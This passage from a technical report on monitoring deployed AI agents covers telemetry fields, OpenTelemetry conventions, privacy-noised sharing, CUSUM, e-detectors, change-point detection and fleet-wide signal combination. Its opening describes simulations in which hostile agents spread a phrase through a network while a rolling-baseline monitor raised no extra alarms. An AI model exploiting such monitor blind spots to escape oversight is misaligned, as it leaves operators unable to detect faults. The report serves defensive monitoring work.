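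In larger simulations, simple retrieval rules replaced the language model. In one network of 100,000 agents, 100 hostile ones spread their phrase to 57% of the rest, but the rolling chart raised no more alarms than in a clean network. When fewer questions were in circulation, a single hostile agent spread its phrase to all the others, and the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 agents or more.

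None of these agents used tools, and the charts tracked answers, not retries or latency. The researchers also calculated their measurement from each complete run, including later steps that a live monitor couldn't have seen. But the arithmetic of the rolling window is the same for any signal, and a slow fault enters the baseline in the same way whether or not an adversary caused it. Learning should change an agent's answers more than how often its tool calls fail. A rolling baseline may therefore be reasonable for answers and a fixed one for retries, though this is an inference the simulations didn't test.

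### What each session record must hold

An operator can only compare groups that the telemetry distinguishes, and can't add a missing field to last month's sessions. Each record needs at least the following:

| Field | What to store | Use in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Agent release, prompt version, tool versions | Separates sessions before and after a change |
| Model | Name requested and name returned | A monitor calibrated on one model can fail on another |
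| Server pool | Pool, region or endpoint, as far as the provider reveals it | Isolates a fault on some of the machines |
| Task type | A label based on the first request | Gives groups that the agent can't influence |
| Retries | Tool calls, failures and repeats as separate counts | Allows rates per session and per call |
| Context length | Highest token count in any model call, including cached tokens | Shows growth that an average over calls would dilute |
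| Compactions | Number in the session | Explains sudden drops in context length |

The operator also has to define where a session ends. Sentry's *AI agent observability* describes a research agent that passes its work to a writing agent. One operator might record this as a single session and another as two. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of repeating a call, the first operator would find repeated calls in 19% of sessions and the second in 10%. The handoff also appears as a tool call, so it affects any rate per call.

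### The OpenTelemetry conventions in late 2026

A common standard would settle some of these definitions, but OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI keep changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.40 added fields for cached tokens, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and split the record of an agent's run into two types. A dashboard query that uses an old field name will return nothing from newer data.

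OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release there. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, older instrumentation keeps using the names from version 1.36 unless the operator opts in to the latest ones, so old and new names coexist. Datadog's *Open Source Hub* notes that OpenTelemetry's Collector, which receives and forwards telemetry, has had a component for normalizing generative AI data since May 2026. Such a component can help make names consistent, but it can't supply a count that a deployment never recorded.

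Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic, points out that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still define a model call differently. Counts also depend on where they are measured, because a gateway records the model calls that pass through it but not the files an agent reads on the user's machine. A deployment measured at the gateway will therefore show fewer tool calls, and probably fewer retries, than an identical one measured inside the agent.

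Wang's overview of the conventions covers model calls, tool calls, tokens and durations, but not retry counts or compactions, so operators will probably need their own fields for both. Wang recommends keeping such fields next to the standard ones, and pinning and testing the version of the conventions in use. When an operator upgrades, running the old and new versions side by side for a few days would show how much of any jump comes from the change in measurement.

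More agents are starting to produce this data. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic launched a public beta in October 2026 that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its developer platform, including traces from the agents it hosts. Covering other frameworks takes longer. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the substantial engineering work each new framework requires, and a trial in which AI agents write the instrumentation and engineers review it.

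### Obstacles to pooling across organizations

A fault at a model provider can affect hundreds of companies, each of which sees only a few odd sessions. If they pooled their telemetry, they might recognize the fault much sooner. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards institute, collects the obstacles to monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in the spring of 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

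Privacy is one obstacle, because activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent. Removing names isn't always enough, as timestamps and details of what an agent did can still identify a user. Privacy rules limited even Anthropic's own engineers in 2025. Contracts are another obstacle, since a vendor may have promised its business customers not to share their data with anyone else. Companies also have little incentive to publish figures that make them look bad, and they regard much of the relevant information as proprietary.

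Companies that agreed to share would still have to reconcile their definitions. One workshop participant complained that metrics were calculated differently for every use case, which made it hard to build common monitoring tools. The model's developer, the company that hosts it and the company that builds a product on it also each have only part of the information.

Rao and colleagues found similar gaps inside single organizations. They list choosing performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, and the barriers they list include detecting drift and having logs scattered across distributed systems. They also note that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system are often late, expensive or unavailable. That is a good reason to use signals such as retries and latency, which an operator can measure without knowing whether the answer was right.

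The NIST report documents what experts said and wrote. It doesn't measure how common each problem is or test any solution. Operational monitoring, the category closest to retries and latency, received a relatively small share of the comments. The workshops also took place before the Claude and Codex cases, which might have drawn more attention to operational monitoring.

### Sharing noisy counts

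Companies could avoid some of the privacy problem by sharing daily counts with random noise added instead of traces. Such a method is differentially private if adding or removing one session changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

One session can change the count of sessions with a retry by at most 1. The usual method then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. That is 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. For comparison, the count varies anyway from day to day, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.7. If each deployment in the example fleet belonged to a different company, the rise from 10% to 11% would look like this:

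| Privacy | Total standard deviation of one count | Signal in one count | Signal in the sum of 20 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 6.7 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| ε = 1 | 6.9 | 0.73 | 3.3 |
| ε = 0.1 | 15.7 | 0.32 | 1.4 |

The signals are in standard deviations. Adding noise for privacy barely reduces the signal at ε = 1, but reduces it by more than half at ε = 0.1. If the companies trusted someone to add up the true counts and add noise only to the total, the signal at ε = 0.1 would still be 3.0.

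These figures are calculated, not measured in a working exchange between companies, and a real exchange would need more noise. The guarantee above covers one session, so protecting a user who runs ten sessions a day takes ten times the noise, which at ε = 1 again means a standard deviation of 14. Correcting for the mix requires a separate count for each group, and adding up ten noisy counts roughly triples the noise. If the companies also share counts of slow sessions and of sessions with long contexts, they have to divide the same privacy budget among all three counts.

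Noise of this size also doesn't protect the company. A competitor who sees a count of 52 learns that the retry rate is about 10%, and a few weeks of counts would reveal it fairly exactly. Companies that want to keep their own rates secret would need a method that reveals only the combined total.

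## Accumulating small deviations over time

In a single deployment of the example fleet, the retry rate rises by 0.75 standard errors. A daily check with a limit of 3 standard errors takes about 82 days on average to detect this rise. A monitor that accumulates evidence from day to day can detect it in under three weeks.

### Weighted averages

The simplest monitor of this kind is an exponentially weighted moving average of the daily z-scores:

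E_t = λ × z_t + (1 − λ) × E_{t−1}

Here z_t is the z-score on day *t*, and λ sets how quickly old days lose weight. With λ = 0.1, yesterday counts 90% as much as today, and a day one week ago counts a little less than half as much. A healthy agent's z-score has a standard deviation of 1, but averaging removes most of that noise, so the standard deviation of E settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.23. A lasting shift of 0.75 in the z-score pulls E toward 0.75, more than three of its own standard deviations.

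The z-scores have to measure deviations from a fixed baseline, because a rolling one would absorb the drift.

### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total of the deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The total S_t starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* makes the total fall on a typical healthy day. With *k* = 0.5, a day at the baseline lowers the total by 0.5, and only a day more than half a standard error above the baseline raises it. The total can't go below zero, so a month of unusually good days doesn't offset a later decline.

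The following illustrative numbers are from one deployment with 500 sessions a day, after its retry rate has risen to 11%. The baseline is 50 sessions with a retry, the standard error is 6.7 sessions, and the limit is *h* = 5.

| Day | Sessions with a retry | z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 49 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
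| 5 | 62 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 56 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 51 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 63 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 57 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 61 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 (alarm) |

The highest day is 1.9 standard errors above the baseline, so even a daily limit of 2 would not have triggered an alert. The alarm comes a little early because these ten days average 56.4 sessions with a retry, slightly more than the 55 expected at a rate of 11%. The table also gives a rough date for the change. The total was last at zero on day 1, which puts the estimated start at day 2, one day after the true start.

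### Delay and false alarms

If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives the average number of days until an alarm:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

Here δ is the true shift in standard errors. When Δ is zero, the result is b². For a healthy deployment, δ is 0, and the formula gives the average time to a false alarm. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, CUSUM compares with a daily limit as follows:

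| True shift (standard errors) | Days to an alarm, daily limit of 3 | Days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 741 | 940 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of 0.75 standard errors almost five times as fast as the daily limit and raises fewer false alarms. The daily limit is slightly faster only for shifts of about 3 standard errors or more, so it makes sense to keep both.

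If the charts are independent, one false alarm every 940 days per chart means one every 16 days across the fleet's 60 charts. Watching for decreases as well halves the interval to about 8 days. Raising *h* to 6.3 reduces the rate to one false alarm every two months across the 60 charts, while the average delay in detecting the shift of 0.75 grows only from 17 to 22 days. This works because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with *h*, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

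A gradual change takes longer to detect. If the retry rate climbs by 0.1 percentage points a week, CUSUM with *h* = 5 raises an alarm after about two months, when the rate is close to 11%. The daily limit takes about three months.

### What can make the false-alarm figure wrong

All these figures assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly, which is never quite true. A baseline estimated from 28 healthy days has a standard error of 1/√28, or 0.19 of a daily standard error. An error of that size hardly affects a daily limit, but it affects CUSUM more because it accumulates from day to day. If the estimate is too low by that amount, every healthy day looks slightly bad, and a chart raises a false alarm about every 210 days instead of every 940. If it is too high by the same amount, the average delay in detecting the shift of 0.75 grows from 17 days to 30.

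The second assumption is that the days are independent. In practice, a difficult customer project or a slow server can last for several days, so a bad day often follows another bad day. Xie gives further reasons to expect dependence in deployed language models, such as users adapting to earlier responses and tools creating feedback loops.

If each day's z-score has a correlation of φ with the previous day's, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of φ with each further day, the variance of a long sum is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be for independent days. With φ = 0.2, that is 1.5 times, so the total wanders further from zero even when nothing has changed. By a rough calculation, this cuts the time between false alarms to about a quarter of its value for independent days, and the 60 charts together produce one about every four days. With φ = 0.4, the time falls to about a tenth.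 An ordinary daily limit is much less sensitive to this correlation, which doesn't change how often a single day exceeds the limit.

The operator can reduce false alarms by removing known patterns, for instance by comparing each Monday with the baseline for Mondays. The operator can also replay healthy data through the chart and raise *h* until false alarms are rare enough. A few months of history contain too few false alarms to estimate their rate, but the operator can build longer histories by drawing whole weeks at random from the recorded data, which keeps most of the correlation between neighboring days.

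The assumption of a normal distribution matters more for latency, which has occasional extreme days, than for counts of several dozen sessions. One day with a z-score of 6 raises the total by 5.5 and triggers an alarm by itself. Capping each day's z-score at 3 prevents this and leaves the extreme days to ordinary alerts.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

CUSUM also has a theoretical justification. In its original form, it works with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the day's data if the change has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. For a normal z-score and a shift of δ, the logarithm of this ratio is

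δ × (z − δ/2).

Adding these logarithms gives the formula for S above, multiplied by δ, with *k* = δ/2. The best allowance is therefore half the shift the operator wants to detect. With *k* = 0.5, the chart is tuned to detect a shift of 1, and an alarm at S = 5 means that the recent data are about 150 (e⁵) times as probable with such a shift as without it.

According to *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), the theorem applies when the distributions before and after the change are both known. CUSUM then has the shortest worst-case average delay among all procedures with the same average time to a false alarm. The worst case is the combination of start date and earlier data that makes the average delay longest.

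The theorem doesn't guarantee the shortest delay for a shift of a different size, a gradual change or an estimated baseline. In the example, tuning the chart to the true shift, with *k* = 0.375 and *h* = 6.3, shortens the delay only slightly, from 17.0 days to 16.4, at the same false-alarm rate.

But the theorem also implies that no other method can guarantee an average delay much below 16 days for this shift if an operator looks only at the daily retry rate of one deployment and accepts one false alarm every 940 days. A faster alarm requires more data, for example from combining the 60 charts into one test.

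### Bounding false alarms with bets

Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors to control false alarms without assuming a full probability distribution for healthy data. Their method has a simple interpretation as a betting game:

1. Every morning, a new imaginary player enters with one dollar and bets that the retry rate has risen.
2. The odds are such that no player can expect to gain money while the agent is healthy.
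3. All players keep betting their entire wealth, and the monitor tracks their combined wealth, M.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a chosen value A.

By day *t*, the players have brought in *t* dollars, so in a healthy system their expected wealth is at most *t*. The same holds for the day of the alarm: expected wealth on that day can't exceed the average number of days until the alarm. Since the wealth is at least A when the alarm sounds, the average time to a false alarm is at least A days. The daily update is

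M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1),

where L_t is the factor by which the day's bets multiply each player's wealth.

In the example fleet, a suitable bet multiplies wealth by 0.11/0.10 = 1.1 for each session with a retry and by 0.89/0.90 = 0.989 for each session without one. If 10% of sessions have a retry, the average multiplier per session is exactly 1. A day of 500 sessions multiplies wealth by 0.77 if 50 of them have a retry and by 1.31 if 55 do. With A = 940, the alarm comes about 20 days after the rate rises to 11%, compared with 17 for CUSUM.

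In exchange for those three days, the operator gets a guarantee that holds even if sessions aren't independent or differ in their chance of a retry. It requires only that, while the agent is healthy, no session's chance of a retry exceeds 10%, given everything that happened before it.

This condition is weaker than CUSUM's assumptions, but correlation between sessions can still cause problems. If a developer's first session on a broken repository needs a retry, the chance that the next one will too is probably well above 10%. The operator can allow for some of this by setting the healthy limit at 10.5%, but detecting a rise to 11% then takes about two months.

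The operator also doesn't need to know the size of the change in advance. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the operator can run three with different bets and monitor their average. If one of the three fits the actual change, averaging adds at most about four days to the delay.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the point difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the difference was never larger than 80, and looked for a rise in the average from −1 or below to above 1. They set the method to run for at least 1,000 games, on average, before a false alarm. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. This shows that the method can handle data that don't fit a standard distribution, but a single famous example is weak evidence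 of typical delays.

A few very late false alarms can also make the average time to a false alarm long, even when many come early. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) notes that an e-detector also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* days to m/A. With A = 940, that is at most 3% for the first four weeks. A stricter version limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but its detection delay grows slowly with how long the system ran before the change.

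Saha and Ramdas extend the method to an unknown baseline. Their detector measures the evidence against every possible constant baseline and raises an alarm only when the evidence is strong against even the best-fitting one. It detects both rises and falls in the signal. With A = 940 and a shift of 0.75, their formula gives a delay of about 24 days, but the formula holds only in the limit of a high threshold and a long healthy history before the change. If the agent was already degraded when monitoring began, the detector would treat that as normal.

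### Learning what to monitor in text

All of these methods require the operator to choose a number to monitor, such as the retry rate, but an agent's answers can get worse in ways that no existing number measures. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that tries to find out what has changed while it monitors. The method trains a classifier on past texts to distinguish recent ones from older ones. The classifier then scores each new text, and scores should be higher after a change. The bet's return is the text's score minus the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample of healthy texts.

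If a new text scores 0.7 and the calibration set averages 0.5, the return is 0.2. The researchers used a betting fraction of 0.5, so combined wealth of 20 would become (20 + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 23.1. The classifier can change after every text, but each bet must be fixed before the next text is revealed, and the classifier must never be trained on the calibration set.

The guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large, because the set only approximates healthy behavior. In simulations, 30 texts were enough, and with 10, false alarms came too early only when the target was 10,000 steps.

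The researchers compared several versions of the method. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another asked a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. An ensemble averaged these two detectors.

| Data | Change | Fastest versions |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Questions, then the ensemble |
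| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | The ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | The vendor updated the model | The ensemble and embeddings |

These versions detected changes faster than monitors that measured a property fixed in advance, even when the researchers gave one such monitor a written description of the real change in the restaurant reviews. The version that used questions found the relevant question by itself ("Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?") and was only slightly slower than a monitor built with full knowledge of the change.

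Each delay is the average number of texts or images between the change and the alarm over repeated runs. A run without an alarm counts as if the alarm had come at the end of the data, after 300 items for the reviews and photographs and 150 for the notes. This makes detectors that often miss a change look faster than they are.

The test on clinical notes is the closest of these to a deployed agent. The notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a February 2026 update, about which the vendor had disclosed little except the date. One question the method found was whether a draft contained unnecessary non-clinical material. The share of such drafts fell from 93% to 60%, and doctors also said that the notes had improved. An alarm therefore indicates a change, but someone still has to decide whether the change is for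 the worse.

Applying the method to agents raises several difficulties. The changes in the reviews and photographs were abrupt and much larger than a rise from 10% to 11%. The theory assumes independent observations, but successive agent sessions often aren't independent. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms for the versions without a language model, but not for the version that uses one to answer questions. They argue that its design gives it the same control over false alarms. That version cost about $13.59 per run on the clinical notes, or at least five cents a note. At that price, monitoring the example fleet's 10,000 daily sessions would cost more than $500 a day. If the provider updates the language model without notice, the monitor itself will drift.

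### Change-point detection in software performance tests

The best field evidence for replacing thresholds comes from database performance testing. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how MongoDB runs thousands of benchmarks, most of them every 2 or 24 hours, to find code changes that make its database slower. At first, engineers inspected graphs of the results. The company later replaced this with automatic thresholds, which triggered an alert when a result differed by more than 10% from the previous run, a run a week earlier or the last stable release. The last two comparisons were meant to catch slow drift.

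Over five months, this system created 2,393 tickets. Engineers selected 160 of them for a second list, and only 24 of those, about 1% of the original tickets, reflected a real change in the software's performance. A single threshold couldn't suit both a noisy benchmark and a steady one with small but real changes.

MongoDB replaced the thresholds with an algorithm called E-divisive means, which examines the whole history of a benchmark:

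1. For every possible split of the history into two parts, it compares the differences between the parts with the differences within each part.
2. It selects the split with the largest contrast.
3. It shuffles the results many times to see how often chance produces an equally large contrast.
4. If chance is an unlikely explanation, it records a change point and repeats the search on each side.

Unlike CUSUM, this method needs no baseline, but it can detect a change only in retrospect, after several more results have come in. At MongoDB, alerts typically arrived five to six days after the faulty code.

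In three months of production use in 2019, the algorithm found 12,321 change points. They came from only 178 versions of the code, because one change can affect many benchmarks. Engineers had tickets for 126 of those versions, and the other 29% or so led to nothing they considered worth tracking. Reviewing the alerts had been too much work for one person, but now one person could do it and still have time for other work.

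Some of the improvement from one useful alert in 100 to about 70 came from grouping, because the old figure counts separate tickets while the new one counts groups of change points from the same version. In an earlier trial, the team examined ten change points that matched no existing ticket. Two were real, four were noise and four were unclear. The trial found every regression that the team already knew about, but it couldn't show how many both systems had missed.

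Correlated noise was a problem here too. Daly and colleagues report that the algorithm handles independent noise very well but not noise that persists over time, such as changes in the speed of rented cloud machines. Engineers had to hide the resulting change points by hand. To recognize these change points, they also ran tests whose results should never change, so any shift had to come from the test machines.

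At the database company DataStax, Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) built *Hunter* on MongoDB's code. They found that random shuffling made the original algorithm's results unstable. In 100 analyses of the same data, it found four change points 43 times, three 50 times and none 7 times. Hunter instead uses a standard t-test, which always gives the same answer for the same data, and searches shorter windows so that a quick fix doesn't hide the regression before it. It usually detects a change within one to two days.

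The team also tested Hunter on data with known changes, which they created by adding network delays to a running database. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it found every change and raised no false alarms. Hunter scored between 0.26 and 0.93 across nine scenarios and beat two other well-known algorithms in all of them. But in the three scenarios with a single change, it never scored above 0.47. Even if Hunter found the real change every time, a score of 0.47 would mean about two false change points for each real one.

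In daily use, the quality of the data mattered at least as much as the algorithm. Hunter raised more false alarms with two weeks of daily results than with a month. One benchmark produced about three change points a month, all false, because it ran on unstable hardware in a private data center. After the team moved the test to a public cloud in September 2021, Hunter raised no more false alarms on it. DataStax has since donated Hunter to the Apache Software Foundation, where it is now called Otava. *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava* (Ingo, 2025) reports that Netflix and Confluent have adopted similar systems, though Ingo has a commercial interest because he sells a service based on Otava.

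None of these data come from agents. A benchmark repeats the same work on machines the team controls, while an agent's users bring different tasks every day. An operator can't move those users to a quieter environment, but could run a fixed set of tasks through the production system every day and look for change points in the retries, latency and context length of those tasks.

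## Combining weak signals across sessions and deployments

CUSUM takes about 17 days to detect the rise from 10% to 11% when it monitors only one deployment's retry rate. The example fleet has 20 deployments with three signals each, so its operator has 60 measurements a day that have all moved slightly. The best way to combine them depends on how many deployments the fault affects and how much of their noise they share.

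### Averaging, and the limit set by shared noise

If every deployment gets worse by the same amount, the operator can average their measurements. The average rises by the same one percentage point as each deployment's measurement but is much less noisy. The variance of an average of *N* independent values is 1/*N* of the variance of one value, so pooling 20 deployments reduces the standard error from 1.34 points to 1.34/√20 = 0.30 and raises the z-score from 0.75 to 1/0.30 = 3.3.

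This works only if the deployments' noise is independent. Suppose shared noise moves all 20 retry rates up or down together by a typical 0.5 points a day, perhaps because the model provider is busier on some days than on others. Every deployment contains the same disturbance, so the average contains all of it. If *s* is the standard error of one deployment and *c* is the standard deviation of the shared noise, the standard deviation of the fleet average is

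√(s²/N + c²) = √(1.34²/20 + 0.5²) = √(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.58 points.

The same one-point rise now has a z-score of 1/0.58, or 1.7. Adding deployments shrinks only the first term:

| Deployments | z-score without shared noise | z-score with shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |

The z-score can't exceed 1/0.5 = 2, however large the fleet grows. With this much shared noise, an unlimited number of deployments provides no more evidence than about seven independent ones (1.34²/0.5² = 7.2).

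Shared noise is barely noticeable in a single deployment, where it raises the daily standard deviation only from 1.34 points to 1.43, but it is the larger part of the noise in the fleet average. An operator who ignored it and set a limit of 3 standard errors, or 0.9 points, would get a false alarm about every 16 days instead of every two years. The operator can estimate the shared noise by measuring how much the fleet average varies over a healthy period. If the standard deviation is 0.58 points and independent variation between sessions accounts for only 0.30, the shared part is √(0.58² − 0.30²) ≈ 0.5 points.

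Some shared noise, such as a weekday effect, is predictable. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) suggests modeling the healthy system and monitoring the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. If a model of weekdays and holidays halved the shared noise to 0.25 points, the z-score would rise from 1.7 to 2.6. Reweighting for the traffic mix can remove another part of the shared noise.

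Combining data over several days also helps, if the shared noise is independent from day to day. CUSUM applied to the fleet average detects a daily shift of 1.7 standard deviations in about five days and a shift of 3.3 in two. But if a disturbance lasts for days, as it would during a holiday week, CUSUM again produces the false alarms described for correlated days.

### Combining three signals from one deployment

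In the example, retry rate, latency and context length have each risen by 0.75 standard errors, so their z-scores add up to 2.25. If their noise is independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √3, so the combined z-score is 2.25/√3 ≈ 1.3.

An agent's retries, latency and context are unlikely to be independent, because one failed call can raise all three. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the sum of the three z-scores has a variance of 3 + 6ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and a z-score of 0.75 for each signal, the combined score is 2.25/√6, or 0.92, which is only 0.17 more than one signal gives alone. Adding more signals with the same z-score and correlation could never raise the score above 0.75/√0.5, or 1.06. Combining 20 such deployments would raise it from 0.92 to 4.1 if their noise were independent.

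Adding z-scores makes sense if the operator expects all the signals to rise. Hotelling's T², which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1931, looks for a deviation in any direction and takes the correlation into account. In general, T² = zᵀR⁻¹z, where z is the list of z-scores and R is the table of correlations between them. For two signals, this is

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

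With a correlation of 0.5 between latency and context length, three possible days look like this:

| Latency (z) | Context length (z) | T² | How often in a healthy deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 5.3 | One day in 14 |
| +2 | 0 | 5.3 | One day in 14 |
| +2 | −2 | 16 | One day in 3,000 |

The last row is unusual because latency and context length normally move together. Two separate charts with a limit of 3 would miss it, but T² would detect it easily. This pattern could appear on a day when the model server was slow and the retrieval index was missing some documents.

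This flexibility gives T² less power to detect a shift in the expected direction. At a rate of one false alarm every two years, T² detects the joint rise in the three signals on about one day in 180, compared with one day in 54 for the sum. T² also treats improvements the same way as deteriorations.

These figures assume that the operator knows the correlations exactly. If the operator estimates the baseline and the correlations from 28 days of data, the limit for three signals must rise from 15.6 to about 24 to keep the same false alarm rate. A single T² for all 60 measurements would require 1,770 correlations, which 28 days of data can't determine. It is more practical to combine the signals within each deployment first, and then combine the deployments.

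Signals may rise together because their averages have all shifted, which is what the operator is looking for. They may also rise together because their noise is correlated, for instance on busy Mondays, while their baselines stay the same. A joint rise is therefore weaker evidence of a shift when the noise is positively correlated. Suppose all three signals are 1.5 standard errors above their baselines today. If their noise is independent, a healthy deployment has a sum this high about once in 210 days. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, this happens about once a month.

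The correlations have to come from a healthy period, or the test may miss the fault. If two signals both jumped by 3 standard errors halfway through the sample, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear to be 0.85, and the test would treat the jump as part of the normal relationship between the signals.

### When only one deployment changes

Averaging across deployments works badly when only one has a fault. Suppose one deployment's retry rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the other 19 stay the same. With a standard error of 1.34 points, that deployment has a z-score of 5/1.34 = 3.7. The fleet average rises by 5/20 = 0.25 points, or 0.8 of its own standard errors.

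If *k* out of *N* deployments shift by the same z-score, the z-score of the average across all *N* is *k*/√*N* times that value. This is higher than the z-score of a single affected deployment only when *k* is larger than √*N*, which means at least five deployments in the example fleet.

To detect faults that affect fewer deployments, the operator can check the largest z-score. This score needs a higher limit because any of the 20 deployments could produce a high value by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of checks. An operator who accepts a probability of 0.00135 a day for the whole fleet gives each deployment 0.00135/20, which corresponds to a limit of 3.8 instead of 3.

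| Change | Daily chance of detection, fleet average | Daily chance of detection, largest z-score |
|---|---|---|
| One point in all 20 deployments | 63% | 2% |
| Five points in one deployment | 1.5% | 46% |

Each method almost always misses the change that the other finds. Running both and allowing each half of the false alarms has little downside, although their limits rise to 3.2 and 4.0 and their chances of detecting the change each is suited for drop to 55% and 40%.

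The operator can remove noise that affects all deployments equally by subtracting the average of the other 19 deployments from each deployment's rate. The faulty deployment then has a z-score of 3.6. But this subtraction also removes a fault that affects the whole fleet, so the operator still needs to monitor the fleet average.

### Fisher's method

Some faults affect more than one deployment but far from all of them. Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines p-values. A p-value is the probability that a healthy deployment would look at least as bad as this one does today. For example, a z-score of 2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.023. The combined statistic is

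F = −2 × Σ ln(p).

A healthy deployment adds 2 to this sum on average, while one with a p-value of 0.01 adds 9.2. If all *N* deployments are healthy and independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*N* degrees of freedom. For the example fleet, F then has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8.9.

When all 20 deployments shift by 0.75 standard errors, F typically rises to about 74, which a healthy fleet reaches once in about 1,100 days. The fleet average detects this shift better, because it typically scores 3.3, which a healthy fleet reaches only once in 2,300 days. When one deployment has a z-score of 3.7, it adds 18.5 to F, which typically rises to about 56. A healthy fleet reaches that about every 23 days, so Fisher's method gives only weak evidence of a change that the largest z-score shows strongly.

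Shared noise affects Fisher's method too. The 0.5 points of shared noise produce a correlation of only 0.12 between any two deployments, but F then varies about 1.7 times as much as the chi-squared distribution implies. The operator would therefore have to set the limit from healthy fleet data.

### Higher criticism

Higher criticism is a way to check whether a group of tests contains too many moderately low p-values. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell his story of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

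Tukey's statistic measures the difference between the observed and expected share of significant tests in standard errors. In his story, it is −0.43, so there is no sign of a real effect. Donoho and Jin's version tries every significance level up to some maximum and keeps the highest score. With the p-values sorted from lowest to highest, so that p₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th lowest, the formula is

HC = the largest value of √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)), usually for i up to N/2.

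Suppose four of the 20 deployments have z-scores of 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 today. The p-values of the other 16 are spread evenly from 0.06 to 0.94, as we would expect from healthy deployments.

| Rank *i* | p-value | Share of deployments, *i*/20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
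| 6 | 0.118 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

Higher criticism is therefore 3.9. It peaks at the fourth deployment, where the share of low p-values most clearly exceeds what chance would produce. On the same data, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Result | How often in a healthy fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet average | z = 1.9 | One day in 33 |
| Largest z-score, with Bonferroni | 2.4 | One day in 6 |
| Fisher's method | F = 62 | One day in 65 |
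| Higher criticism | 3.9 | One day in 14 |

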